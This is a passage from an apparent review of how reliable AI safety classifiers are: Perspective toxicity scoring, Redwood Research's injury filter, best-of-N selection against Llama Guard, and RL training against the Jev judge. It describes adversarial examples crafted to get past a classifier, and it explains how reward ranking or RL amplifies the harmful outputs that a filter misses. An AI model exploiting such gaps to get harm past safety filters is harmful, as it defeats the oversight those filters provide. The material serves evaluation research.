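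The over-sampling helps explain why the errors are so large. Of the 100 texts in each group, about 35 came from the lowest band. If that band held half of the model's output, each of its texts would represent 1.4% of the total. A single text that all its raters called toxic would then add 0.014 to the average, which is most of the reported 0.02.

The design was good for finding false alarms. If 90% of a model's output falls in the lowest band and 1% in the highest, a sample of 300 under this design contains 45 texts from the highest band, while a random sample of the same size would contain about three. If people judge 40 of those 45 harmless, the share of false alarms in that band is between about 76% and 95%.

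The toxic texts that a classifier misses are in the low bands, where the same design does worse than a random sample. It takes 105 texts from the lowest band, while random sampling would take about 270. If people find nothing toxic among the 105, up to 2.8% of the band could still be toxic, at 95% confidence. That would be 2.5% of all output, or two and a half times as much text as the highest band contains. With 270 texts, the limit would be 1.1% of the band. If 0.5% of the band were toxic, a sample of 105 would have a 59% chance of containing no toxic text.

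The raters marked some low-scoring texts as toxic. DeepMind reported a correlation between human and Perspective scores within the lowest band for the filtered model, which it could not have calculated if every human score there had been zero. It published a detailed analysis of the false alarms after detoxification but no comparable count of the toxic texts that Perspective missed. The study is therefore good evidence that high scores had become unreliable, but much weaker evidence about how much toxic text received low scores.

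### What has replaced Perspective scores

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective API will remain active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for closing the API.

Scores from different years had stopped being comparable well before that, because Jigsaw kept retraining the classifier, often without telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts that counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the texts were the same. Rescoring the outputs of 37 language models on a public benchmark produced 24 changes in their ranking. DeepMind's comparisons between its own versions are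 unaffected if it scored them all at about the same time, but its figure of 0.01 is not comparable with one from a later year.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They argue that when one tool does both jobs, its errors go unnoticed in both the filtering and the evaluation. DeepMind's training filter is one of their examples, though DeepMind did have people check the results. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights reported alongside them. They consider guard models such as Llama Guard an imperfect replacement because whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition of harm, and researchers rarely track prompt versions carefully.

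Academic practice has changed unevenly. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) still scored continuations of 1,200 RealToxicityPrompts openings with Perspective, using the old threshold of 0.5. *TriEval* (2026) used a language model as the judge instead, because changes to Perspective make results hard to reproduce. A judge model with fixed weights solves that problem, but it can still raise false alarms, as Qwen3Guard did in the experiment with Jev.

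AI companies now mostly use their own automated tests, and some have people check the content those tests flag. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the automated safety results for text were slightly worse than for the previous model. Reviewers read the flagged content and found that the worse results came overwhelmingly from false alarms or minor violations. This agrees with the 2021 finding, and the model card likewise doesn't report how many violations the automated tests missed.

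Another response to scores near the floor is to make the test harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's earlier standard tests had become relatively saturated, so it now uses conversations based on real use that existing models handled badly. More failures make it easier to tell two models apart. But OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so they can't be used to estimate how much harm remains in ordinary use.

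## Human labels on 100,000 story completions: Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, built a filter to catch a deliberately simple kind of harm in a story-writing model's outputs (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The lab then collected at least two human labels for each of 100,033 sentences sampled at random from the model's ordinary outputs. By comparison, DeepMind's raters had judged 300 texts per version.

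### The task and the filter

The story-writing model was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on fan fiction. It received three sentences from a story and had to add a fourth in which no one was injured. The researchers used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes. The choice was arbitrary, but non-experts could recognize injuries fairly easily and small models could learn to detect them.

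Redwood Research classed a completion as injurious if its most natural reading introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Injuries included illness, death, and anything at least as bad as a cut or bruise.

The proxy classifier was DeBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, each with a prompt and a completion. It scored each completion from 0 to 1 for the probability of an injury. The system drew completions from GPT-Neo until one scored below a threshold or it had made 100 attempts.

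Ziegler and colleagues compared four versions of the classifier. They trained the baseline only on ordinary story snippets. For the other three, they replaced a growing share of those snippets with examples designed to fool earlier versions. People wrote some of these examples by hand, a language model paraphrased others, and people produced the rest with software that suggested wording changes.

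The researchers applied only mild optimization pressure. They never trained GPT-Neo against the classifier, and during development they compared classifiers at thresholds that gave a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, which best-of-N sampling reaches with an N between 3 and 4. The results therefore apply to a lightly filtered model, and a model that had learned to exploit the classifier could do much worse.

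### A threshold set by story quality

A lower threshold lets through fewer injuries but also blocks more harmless sentences. To decide how low they could set it, the researchers asked people to compare pairs of unfiltered completions and pick the better one. They could then use these judgments to calculate, for any threshold, how often the completions that passed had won. A win rate of 50% would mean that filtering had no effect on quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the lower end of the win rate's 95% interval stayed above 48%.

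The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter rejected a completion even when the classifier gave it a 99.8% chance of being harmless. Like Perspective's scores, the classifier's scores overstate the risk in ordinary text, because the researchers balanced the training data so that about half of it was injurious. If a score of 0.174% were accurate for that balanced data, it would correspond to about a 0.004% chance of an injury in the test set, where injuries were much rarer.

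In a final check on 5,000 prompts, filtered completions scored between 49.2% and 49.6% against unfiltered ones. Most comparisons were automatic ties because the filter would have accepted the unfiltered completion anyway. When the baseline filter did change the outcome, the replacement completion won between 47% and 48% of the time (calculated from the reported figures), which is still a small loss.

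The filter could be this strict because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Filan (2022) raised this point in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, and Ziegler agreed that strict filtering would probably reduce quality more on a task with fewer acceptable answers. A chatbot that blocked a quarter of its harmless answers would be little use for many questions.

### Two or three misses among 2,447 injuries

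For the test set, the researchers drew random snippets from the story archive and had GPT-Neo write the completions, without selecting for injuries. Two people labelled each snippet, and a more trusted labeller settled the 391 disagreements. In the final labels, 2,447 completions (2.4%) were injurious. The table gives the results for each classifier, with an estimate in the last column of how often the whole system, with its repeated draws, would still return an injury.

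| Training data | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Injuries missed | Injuries after filtering (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story snippets only (baseline) | 0.174% | 25.5% | 2 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) |
| Hand-written examples added | 0.208% | 27.0% | 3 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) |
| Paraphrases also added | 0.174% | 27.8% | 2 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) |
| Tool-assisted examples also added | 0.180% | 24.5% | 2 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |

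The baseline's sensitivity was 99.9%, far above the figures for guard models, but reaching it meant rejecting about 24,900 harmless completions, ten for every injury it caught.

Ziegler and colleagues did not report an interval for the share of injuries missed, but one can be calculated from their counts. They observed 2 misses in 2,447, or 0.08%, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 0.01% to 0.30%.

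A similar calculation gives the residual harm. The baseline accepted about 73,000 completions, of which 2 (0.003%) were injurious. The exact interval runs from about 0.0003% to 0.01%, or from one injurious completion in 300,000 to one in 10,000. Even after more than 200,000 human labels, its ends differ by a factor of about 30.

These counts are too small to rank the four classifiers. All four judged the same snippets, so only their disagreements can help rank them. The baseline and the final classifier each missed two injuries, one of which they both missed, so they tied. Even a perfect classifier would have beaten the baseline on only two snippets, which could easily be chance. Distinguishing rates this low would take many more labels. The researchers also compared the classifiers at higher thresholds, where each missed more injuries, and still saw no meaningful difference.

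### From single completions to the whole system

The figure of 2 in 73,000 describes individual completions, whereas a user of the system would see the first completion that passes the filter for each prompt.

Suppose that half of the prompts are peaceful, and all their completions are harmless and pass the filter. The other half are battle scenes, for which only 10 in 100 completions pass, and one of those 10 contains an injury the filter missed. In a test set with 100 completions of each kind, 110 would pass, and one of those (0.9%) would contain an injury. But the system keeps drawing completions for each battle scene until one passes, so one in ten of its battle scenes would contain an injury, which is a failure rate of 5% across all prompts.

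Ziegler told Filan that the team noticed this problem only after collecting the labels. Labelling each classifier's filtered output separately would have taken four times as many labels, so the researchers reweighted the labels they had. For each accepted completion, they drew 100 more completions of the same prompt and measured what share the classifier accepted. They weighted the completion by one divided by that share, so a completion from a prompt with 10% acceptance counted ten times. The last column of the table gives the weighted results.

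The weights make the estimate sensitive to a single miss. They add up to roughly the size of the test set, about 100,000, because prompts with low acceptance rates contribute fewer completions, but each one has a larger weight. The baseline's estimate of 0.003% therefore means that its two misses had a combined weight of about 3. One more missed injury at the maximum weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about 0.1%, more than thirty times the published figure.

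The researchers calculated their intervals with the bootstrap, which redraws the test set at random many times and records how much the estimate varies. This method can't account for kinds of misses that were absent from the original sample. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the true error bars are probably wider, and that they had likely missed a few high-weight injuries that would substantially raise the failure rate. The lower end of each interval, zero, is also impossible unless the labels were wrong, because every classifier let some injuries through.

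### Disputed labels among the last few misses

The four classifiers made nine misses between them, but these came from only four snippets. The researchers published all four with their own judgments.

| What the completion suggests | Researchers' judgment | Classifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone called Alex died forgotten | Clearly injurious | All except the final one |
| Someone had a past life, and so presumably died | Technically injurious, but far from a direct description | All four |
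| Logan "didn't look so good" at an earlier meeting | Probably injured or ill, but possibly drunk | Only the final one |
| A person with a cut arm needs someone to stay for a few nights | Arguably worse than expected, but open to other readings | Only the one with hand-written examples |

If only the clear case counts as an injury, the first three classifiers have one miss each and the final one has none. One could then report that training on examples designed to fool the classifier eliminated every clear miss, but with the original labels, the same training had no measurable effect. The difference comes from three labels out of 100,033, and neither result would be statistically convincing. Even with no misses, the exact interval for the final classifier's miss rate would extend to 0.15%, well above the baseline's observed rate.

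Part of the ambiguity came from a miscommunication with the company supplying the labels, which left "Unsure" out of the possible answers for the test set. Labellers had to answer "Yes" or "No" even in borderline cases. In the training data they could answer "Unsure", and the researchers treated that answer as injurious to make the classifier cautious.

The broad definition of injury was also a problem. Ziegler told Filan that he would rather have measured failures with a narrow definition and trained the classifier on a wider one, to leave a margin of safety. Instead, the classifier had to catch everything in the wide definition, including hints about dead relatives, to get a perfect score. A few doubtful labels would hardly have mattered if the classifier had missed hundreds of harmful outputs, but it missed so few that these labels made up most of the evidence.

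Even so, this human panel raised very few false alarms. Of the roughly 73,000 completions that the baseline accepted, it marked only 2 as injurious. Even if both labels were wrong, its false-alarm rate on these completions would probably be no higher than 0.01%. A guard model with a false-alarm rate of 1% would have wrongly flagged about 730 of them, making the real misses hard to find. Double labelling helped, and so did the material, since many sentences in a story clearly involve no injury.

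The panel's own misses are harder to assess, but the disagreements give a rough idea of how often two labellers might overlook the same injury. If one labeller had overlooked a real injury in all 391 cases, and the labellers made such errors independently, each would have overlooked about 9% of the injuries. Both would have overlooked about 19 of the same injuries in the whole test set, or about 4 if only half of the disagreements were of this kind.

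The classifier may have rejected most of these injuries, as it did with nearly all the labelled ones. But if it accepted two, the true number of misses would be double the reported number. The classifier and the labellers are quite likely to miss the same injuries, because a hint too subtle for two readers may also be too subtle for a classifier trained on similar readers' labels.

The test set was also less varied than its size suggests. The researchers had accidentally trained GPT-Neo mostly on the start of an alphabetical archive, where stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider were over-represented. The prompts came from the whole archive, but GPT-Neo wrote the completions. Ziegler conceded to Filan that the test might therefore cover only a particular kind of injury. A larger sample from the same generator would narrow the interval without fixing the lack of variety.

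### What the researchers later said about the result

A random sample rarely contains failures that occur only on unusual inputs, so the researchers also used adversarial testing, in which people search for harmful text that the classifier will pass. People took about twice as long to find such text for the final classifier as for the baseline. Redwood's first announcement presented this improvement too favourably, and members of the team have since said so several times.

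In August 2022, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for a far lower failure rate, and training on the adversarial examples had not measurably improved reliability on ordinary stories. A month later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), Ziegler called the tone of the announcement too positive and regretted giving a misleading impression. Ziegler also suggested that much of the apparent gain may have come from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the adversarial examples.

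The post also describes a clear failure. In about 40 minutes, a team member used the rewriting software to produce a completion in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass. The rest of the sentence is a strange list of patrol boats and spying methods that GPT-Neo would hardly ever write by itself, so the example adds little to the estimate for ordinary stories. But it does show that the classifier could give a very low score even to an explicit death.

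Buck Shlegeris, one of the paper's co-authors, repeated the criticism years later in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Greenblatt. He recalled that Redwood had felt pressure to look strong and competent while competing with Anthropic for staff, and he called the project's definition of failure "kind of dumb and fake". These corrections mainly concern how well the classifier resisted deliberate attacks, and they don't change the counts from the random test set.

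The counts are from 2022, for a small classifier and a story-writing model that is now obsolete. Developers now use much larger guard models to judge chatbots' answers, so the 0.003% figure does not indicate how many harmful answers those models miss. The width of the interval remains relevant, because an estimate based on two observed misses has the same relative uncertainty for any classifier.

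## Llama Guard as the filter and the HarmBench classifier as the gold standard

Redwood Research's system returned the first completion that passed its filter. Wachi and colleagues studied systems that instead use a reward model to choose among several passing responses, and asked how this choice affects the harmful responses that a filter misses. Their main experiment used Llama Guard 3 as the filter and, as the gold standard, a classifier that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) released with *HarmBench*, their collection of harmful requests.

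### How the pipeline chooses a response

The pipeline handles each prompt in three steps:

1. A language model draws N responses, independently of one another.
2. A guard model gives each response a safety score between 0 and 1, and the pipeline discards responses below a threshold.
3. A reward model scores the quality of the remaining responses, and the pipeline returns the highest-scoring one. If none remain, it returns nothing.

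The guard model is only a constraint here. A response that barely reaches the threshold counts the same as one with a perfect safety score, so all the optimization pressure comes from the reward model. In reinforcement learning against a safety judge, by contrast, training directly rewards harmful responses that the judge misclassifies as safe.

Wachi and colleagues use the term "safety hacking" for returning a response that passes the filter but is truly harmful. The term is slightly misleading, since nothing in the pipeline tries to get around the filter. Wachi and colleagues separate two causes. Contamination is the harm that the guard model lets through, and amplification is the extra harm when the reward model ranks those responses above harmless ones. Choosing at random among a prompt's passing responses would involve contamination but no amplification.

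### How many draws it takes to find a rare miss

Suppose that each draw has a probability ε of being harmful and passing the filter. In the worst case, the reward model scores every such response above every harmless one, so the pipeline returns a harmful response whenever the N draws include at least one. A single draw avoids this with probability 1 − ε, and all N draws avoid it with probability (1 − ε)^N. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore:

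1 − (1 − ε)^N

Because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), the chance of avoiding harm is at most e^(−Nε). To push that chance down to δ, it is enough to draw:

N = (1/ε)·ln(1/δ)

With ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, this is 1,000 × ln 20, or about 3,000 draws. With that many draws, a filter that misses one response in a thousand would return a harmful answer 95% of the time. Even with 256 draws, it would do so 23% of the time.

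The guard model's scores can be very accurate on average in such a case. In the paper's example of one harmless and one harmful response, a threshold of 0.95 and an ε of 0.1% correspond to a root-mean-square error of only 0.03 in the safety score. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a filter performs under heavy selection.

Real reward models don't rank every harmful response first, so Wachi and colleagues also proved a more general bound. Pick any reward score *t*. Let *a* be the probability that a draw is harmless, passes the filter and scores above *t*, and let *h* be the same probability for a harmful draw. The pipeline is certain to return a harmful response if at least one harmful draw beats *t* and no harmless one does, which happens with probability:

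(1 − *a*)^N − (1 − *a* − *h*)^N

The first term is the chance that no harmless passing response scores above *t*. The second subtracts the chance that no passing response, harmless or harmful, scores above *t*. If 1% of draws are harmful responses that pass the filter and outscore every possible harmless response, then *a* is 0, *h* is 0.01, and the bound is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

As N grows, only the highest reward scores matter. Suppose *t* can be raised with N so that the expected number of harmless responses scoring above it approaches zero while the expected number of harmful ones grows without limit. The probability of a harmful answer then approaches 1, however few harmful responses pass the filter. If harmless responses dominate the highest scores instead, that probability approaches 0. These results hold in the limit, and a practical N may be far too small to approach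 it.

### A toy problem in which the truth is known

Wachi and colleagues first simulated the pipeline with invented responses. Of the sampled responses, 39% are harmless and pass the filter, 1% are harmful and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The harmless responses that pass have a true quality of 0.8, and the harmful ones 0.2. The reward model adds a normally distributed error to the true quality, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for harmless responses and 1.0 for harmful ones.

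At N = 1, 2.3% of the returned responses were harmful, close to the expected 2.5% (1% divided by 40%). At N = 8,192, 99.96% were harmful, and average true quality had fallen from 0.786 to 0.200.

The sizes of the errors explain the change. With 8,192 draws, about 3,200 harmless and 82 harmful responses pass. The largest of 3,200 errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 is about 0.7, so the highest-scoring harmless response scores about 1.5. The largest of 82 errors with a standard deviation of 1.0 is about 2.4, so the highest-scoring harmful response scores about 2.6, which is higher than any harmless response.

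When the researchers gave the harmful responses the same small error as the harmless ones, the rate of harmful answers fell to zero by N = 32. At an intermediate error of 0.6, the rate was 70% at N = 8,192. With random choice among the passing responses, it stayed near 2.5% throughout. A large N is therefore harmless, and can even help, unless the reward model overestimates harmful responses more than harmless ones. The toy problem assumes a fivefold difference in the errors, so it can't show how common such differences are in real reward models.

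### The experiment with 714 harmful requests

For the language-model experiment, the researchers took 714 test prompts from three public collections of harmful requests, including HarmBench. They sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Alibaba. A response passed the filter if Llama Guard 3 gave it at least a 95% probability of being safe. On a separate set of 179 prompts, about 83% of responses passed, presumably because many were refusals.

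The main reward model was Beaver, from the Safe RLHF project. Its developers trained it to predict which response people would find more helpful and used a separate model for harm, so it would not be surprising if Beaver gave a high score to a helpful answer to a harmful request. For comparison, Wachi and colleagues used a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with the same responses, filter decisions and HarmBench labels.

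They also repeated the Beaver runs using Google's guard model ShieldGemma as the filter, setting its threshold so that about the same share of responses passed. The table gives the percentage of returned responses that the HarmBench classifier flagged. The last two columns split the result at N = 256 into prompts where only flagged responses passed the filter and prompts where unflagged responses also passed but a flagged one scored highest.

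| Filter | Reward model | N = 1 | N = 256 | Only flagged responses passed | Flagged response outscored the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The reward models start from the same rate because there is nothing to rank at N = 1. As N grew, Beaver selected more flagged answers and Skywork selected fewer. Beaver's own score kept rising with N. The researchers also had GPT-5 mini rate the selected responses, telling it to give low marks to both harmful and useless answers, and its ratings fell as N grew.

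At N = 256, the pipeline uses every response the researchers drew, so each prompt contributes one selected response. The rates correspond to about 95 flagged responses with Beaver and 48 with Skywork. A flagged response outscored every unflagged one that had passed the filter for about 83 prompts with Beaver and 37 with Skywork. Even if the two sets of prompts didn't overlap, a split of 83 to 37 would be more than four standard errors from an even one, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

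### What the split between the two kinds of win can show

Wachi and colleagues attribute the rise with Beaver to reward ranking because the "only flagged" part shrank as N increased, while the other part grew. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a similar shift would occur even if the pipeline chose at random. With one draw, a flagged response is the only candidate, so it always falls in the "only flagged" part. With more draws, most prompts also have an unflagged passing response, so the flagged answers move to the other part. That part also grew with Skywork, from zero to 5.3%, although the total fell.

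The comparison with random choice among the same passing responses is better evidence. Beaver's rate rose further above that baseline as N increased. The change from Beaver to Skywork is even better evidence because only the ranking differs.

The percentages reported for ShieldGemma are precise enough to recover the counts. At N = 256, the filter rejected every response to 9 of the 714 prompts. Of the remaining 705 prompts, 421 had no flagged responses among those that passed, 7 had only flagged ones, and 277 had both flagged and unflagged ones. Beaver ranked a flagged response first for 97 of the 277. Depending on how often the reward model preferred flagged responses, the rate could have been anywhere from 1% (never) to 40% (always). Beaver's 14.8% is well below the worst case in the formula, but a different ranking could clearly raise or lower the rate a lot.

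The increase with ShieldGemma, from 12.1% to 14.8%, is less certain. The standard errors are 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, so if the two estimates were independent, the difference would be about 1.6 standard errors. Both estimates use the same prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller, but the researchers call this check qualitative.

The rates also leave out cases in which no response passes. With ShieldGemma, that happened in 14.2% of cases at N = 1 but 1.3% at N = 256. Prompts whose responses the filter almost always rejects therefore get little weight at N = 1 but full weight at N = 256, like the battle scenes in the Redwood example. This could raise the rate even if the selection doesn't favor harmful responses. Random choice among the passing responses is affected in the same way, so the comparison with that baseline is still fair.

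### What regularized selection guarantees

Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which they shorten to cPes, as a way to limit amplification. Instead of always returning the top-scoring response, the pipeline draws one at random from those that passed, with higher-scoring responses more likely. It first clips the reward scores to a fixed range of width *R*, then gives each response the weight:

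max(0, (score − λ)/β)

Here λ is the value that makes the weights average 1. The constant β controls the strength of selection. A small β puts most of the weight on the highest scores, while a large β brings the choice closer to random.

If a share *r* of the passing responses to a prompt is harmful, the method returns a harmful one with probability at most:

*r* + √((*R*/β)·*r*·(1 − *r*))

N doesn't appear in this bound, so drawing more responses can't push the risk towards 100%. But the bound is loose. In the toy problem, with *r* = 2.5%, *R* = 4 and β = 1, it allows up to 34% harmful answers, while the simulated rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. The paper's proof shows that no weight can exceed 1 + *R*/β, which is 5 here, so the harmful rate can be at most five times *r*, a tighter limit of 12.5%. With β reduced to 0.02, the simulated rate at N = 8,192 rose to 15.2%, because the choice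 was again close to taking the maximum.

The method can't remove harmful responses that the filter has already passed. It also isn't always safer than choosing the highest-scoring response. With Skywork at N = 256, ordinary selection returned flagged responses for 6.8% of prompts, and the regularized version did so for 8.7%. When a reward model tends to rank harmless responses first, weakening its influence makes the result worse. A developer who doesn't know whether their reward model does this may still want the guarantee, but using it requires an estimate of *r*, which the filter can't provide.

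The guarantee and the theorems about N assume that the pipeline draws all its responses independently, then filters and ranks them once. They don't cover systems that use the scores to revise their answers or that search step by step. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such systems could amplify the filter's errors more, but they didn't test this.

### How people have checked the HarmBench classifier

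All the rates in the language-model experiment depend on the HarmBench classifier, and Wachi and colleagues collected no human labels to check it.

Mazeika and colleagues built the classifier from Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat by training it to imitate GPT-4. They first adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its verdicts agreed well with human labels. Then, in each of 15 rounds, they had GPT-4 and the current classifier judge 10,000 to 15,000 responses, added those on which the two disagreed to the training data, and retrained the classifier from the original model.

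The HarmBench classifier counts a response as harmful if the chatbot clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the attempt failed. For example, code for a keylogger counts even if it contains errors. This is a sensible way to test whether a chatbot refuses, but some flagged responses would be useless to an attacker. Llama Guard 3 applies its own list of harm categories, so some disagreements between the two classifiers may reflect different definitions of harm.

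HarmBench also includes 100 requests for copyrighted text. Mazeika and colleagues check responses to those by looking for actual passages from the protected works, because an imitation is hard to distinguish from an attempted copy. Wachi and colleagues mention no such exception, so they may have applied their gold-standard classifier to some responses its developers never meant it for.

Mazeika and colleagues reported 93.2% agreement with human labels on about 600 responses, roughly half of which the classifier had flagged. They had used the same set to adjust GPT-4's instructions, which may have inflated the result somewhat. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) rechecked 596 responses from this validation set. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on 400 responses from another set, and the HarmBench classifier came third.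 *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) used 300 examples, including 100 harmless ones that resembled harmful requests.

| Check | Responses | Agreement with people | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | about 600 | 93.2% | – | – |
| Gao | 596 | 90.1% | 97.4% | 16% |
| Mu | 400 | 88.3% | – | – |
| Chao and colleagues | 300 | 78.3% | 87.3% | 26.8% |

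Gao's false-alarm rate is calculated from the reported precision, sensitivity and accuracy. Gao's figures imply about 59 errors, compared with 41 in the original check on nearly the same responses. Gao ran a compressed version of the classifier, but compression changed only about 8 verdicts, so most of the difference in errors is unexplained.

Agreement can be much lower on difficult cases. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) gathered human labels for 6,642 responses that a different automated judge had already flagged, and balanced the set so that half the responses were harmful. On answers to undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one chatbot and 58% for another, where guessing would give 50%. The flagged answers in Wachi and colleagues' experiment are also a selected group, because Llama Guard 3 had confidently passed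 them all.

### How much of the 9.1% could be false alarms

The false-alarm rates of 16% and 26.8% can't apply to this experiment. If the classifier wrongly flagged 16% of harmless responses, it would have flagged more than 9.1% of the passing responses even if none were harmful. The harmless responses in the experiment were probably easier to judge, since refusals are common and rarely look like compliance. But the false-alarm rate could still have been 9%, which would be enough to explain nearly the whole result.

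Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. With Gao's precision of 83.5%, the 9.1% would become 7.6%. That correction is probably too small here because the filter changes the share of flagged responses that are harmful. Suppose the HarmBench classifier flags 100 responses, of which 80 are harmful. If the filter then rejects 70% of the harmful ones but only 10% of the false alarms, 24 harmful responses and 18 false alarms remain. Precision falls from 80% to 57%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

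Precision also varies with the chatbot. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) reported that the classifier's false-positive rate on text ranged from 1% for GPT-4o to 43% for a model with a special defence against harmful output.

The closest human check comes from *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which used a smaller chatbot from the same family, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The researchers sent it thousands of altered versions of harmful requests, had two automated judges score about four million responses, and labelled 500 responses by hand without seeing the verdicts. They left out 37 that they were unsure about. The second judge, called Granite, played a role similar to the filter's:

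- When the HarmBench classifier flagged a response that Granite had passed, people judged 61 of 84 harmful (73%).
- When both judges passed a response, people judged 3 of 96 harmful (3%, with an interval from 1% to 9%).

If these rates carried over, about 6.6 of the 9.1 percentage points would be real harm and 2.5 would be false alarms. The responses that both classifiers passed would add about 2.8 points of missed harm, for a total of roughly 9.5%. The two errors would almost cancel, but only by coincidence. The interval for missed harm alone would put the total between about 7.5% and 15%. These figures are only a rough guide, because Granite isn't Llama Guard 3 and the altered requests may have produced unusual responses.

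The same audit gives a reason to worry more about misses than about false alarms. Three of the 96 responses were harmful. At that rate, the 3.8 million responses that both judges passed would include about 119,000 harmful ones. The HarmBench classifier correctly flagged only about 8,900 harmful responses, so its sensitivity on that collection would be about 6% (range 2% to 13%), compared with 97.4% in Gao's check. The human labellers counted even partial or degraded harmful content, which may explain some of the difference.

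### Which results depend on the gold standard

The theorems and the toy problem hold for any definition of harm, so they don't depend on the HarmBench classifier. They show that a good filter can fail under heavy selection.

The difference between Beaver and Skywork is the most trustworthy of the measured results. As with the trend in the medical-question experiment, errors that occur at the same rates for both reward models can shrink the measured difference but can't reverse it, so the true difference would be at least the measured 6.6 points. The rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is a little less secure because both the ranking and the mix of prompts change between N = 1 and N = 256.

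However, constant error rates are a strong assumption. Beaver may favour long answers that sound cooperative but contain nothing harmful, and the HarmBench classifier may be especially likely to flag those. Skywork may favour refusals, which are easy to classify correctly. If so, part of the difference would come from the classifier.

People could test this with little effort. At N = 256, the two reward models together selected at most about 143 flagged responses, and a few people could read them in a day or two to count the false alarms for each reward model. Finding the harm that both Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier missed would take more work, because the pipeline also returned more than 600 responses per reward model that neither classifier had flagged.

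## A safety judge as a training reward, checked by two guard models and by people

In the *Jev-as-a-Reward* experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two chatbots against Jev, a commercial safety judge, and tracked the results with two synthetic gold standards, models that had no influence on the training. Two human raters then labeled 200 of the responses that both Jev and a gold standard had passed. Their labels give a rough idea of how far off the gold standards were.

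### A judge that returns only a probability

The company TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026. Jev takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without explanation. In *Typed Decision Models*, a review of the first studies of Jev, Tang and Zheng (2026) note that TypeSafe has not published the model's architecture, training data or training reward. They also note that its probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and never reach zero.

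Lee and colleagues asked Jev whether a response "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society". Jev's confidence is the larger of *p*, the probability it gives to "yes", and 1 − *p*. They counted an answer as confident if its confidence was at least 0.93, the lowest threshold at which such answers were at least 95% accurate on 100 human-labelled responses. So a response with *p* below 0.07 is a confident pass, and one with *p* of 0.93 or more is a confident flag.

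Such thresholds are useful when a developer wants to use a cheap judge for the clear cases and a more expensive one for the rest. The confident passes never reach the expensive judge, so any harmful responses among them go unnoticed. Lee and colleagues call these responses confident misses.

They propose a validation protocol with four stages for any judge of this kind:

1. Choose the question and the threshold.
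2. Test the judge on human-labelled responses.
3. Train a chatbot against the judge and measure how much harm it confidently passes.
4. Have people label responses from the end of training.

A developer would repeat most of this when the judge changes. The researchers set only the threshold rule in advance and drew the other criteria from their results, so a "pass" in the third stage describes what happened in this study, not whether the judge met a standard set beforehand.

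### How the chatbots learned from Jev

The chatbots were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba. Lee and colleagues trained them with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. At each of 300 steps, the chatbot wrote 8 responses to each of 32 prompts, for a total of 76,800 responses in a full run. For each prompt, GRPO subtracts the average of the 8 rewards from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. It then makes the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If all 8 rewards are equal, the chatbot learns nothing from that prompt.

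About 40% of the prompts were harmful requests, and responses to these received a reward of 1 − *p*. The other prompts were ordinary requests or harmless ones that sounded risky. For these, the reward was one minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal, so the chatbot could not get the maximum reward by refusing everything. Some runs also rewarded helpfulness on these prompts.

The main gold standard was Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the larger version of Alibaba's guard model, which scored all 76,800 responses in each run. Lee and colleagues counted its "unsafe" label as harmful and its "controversial" label as safe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model with public weights, scored every response to a harmful request and a fifth of the other responses.

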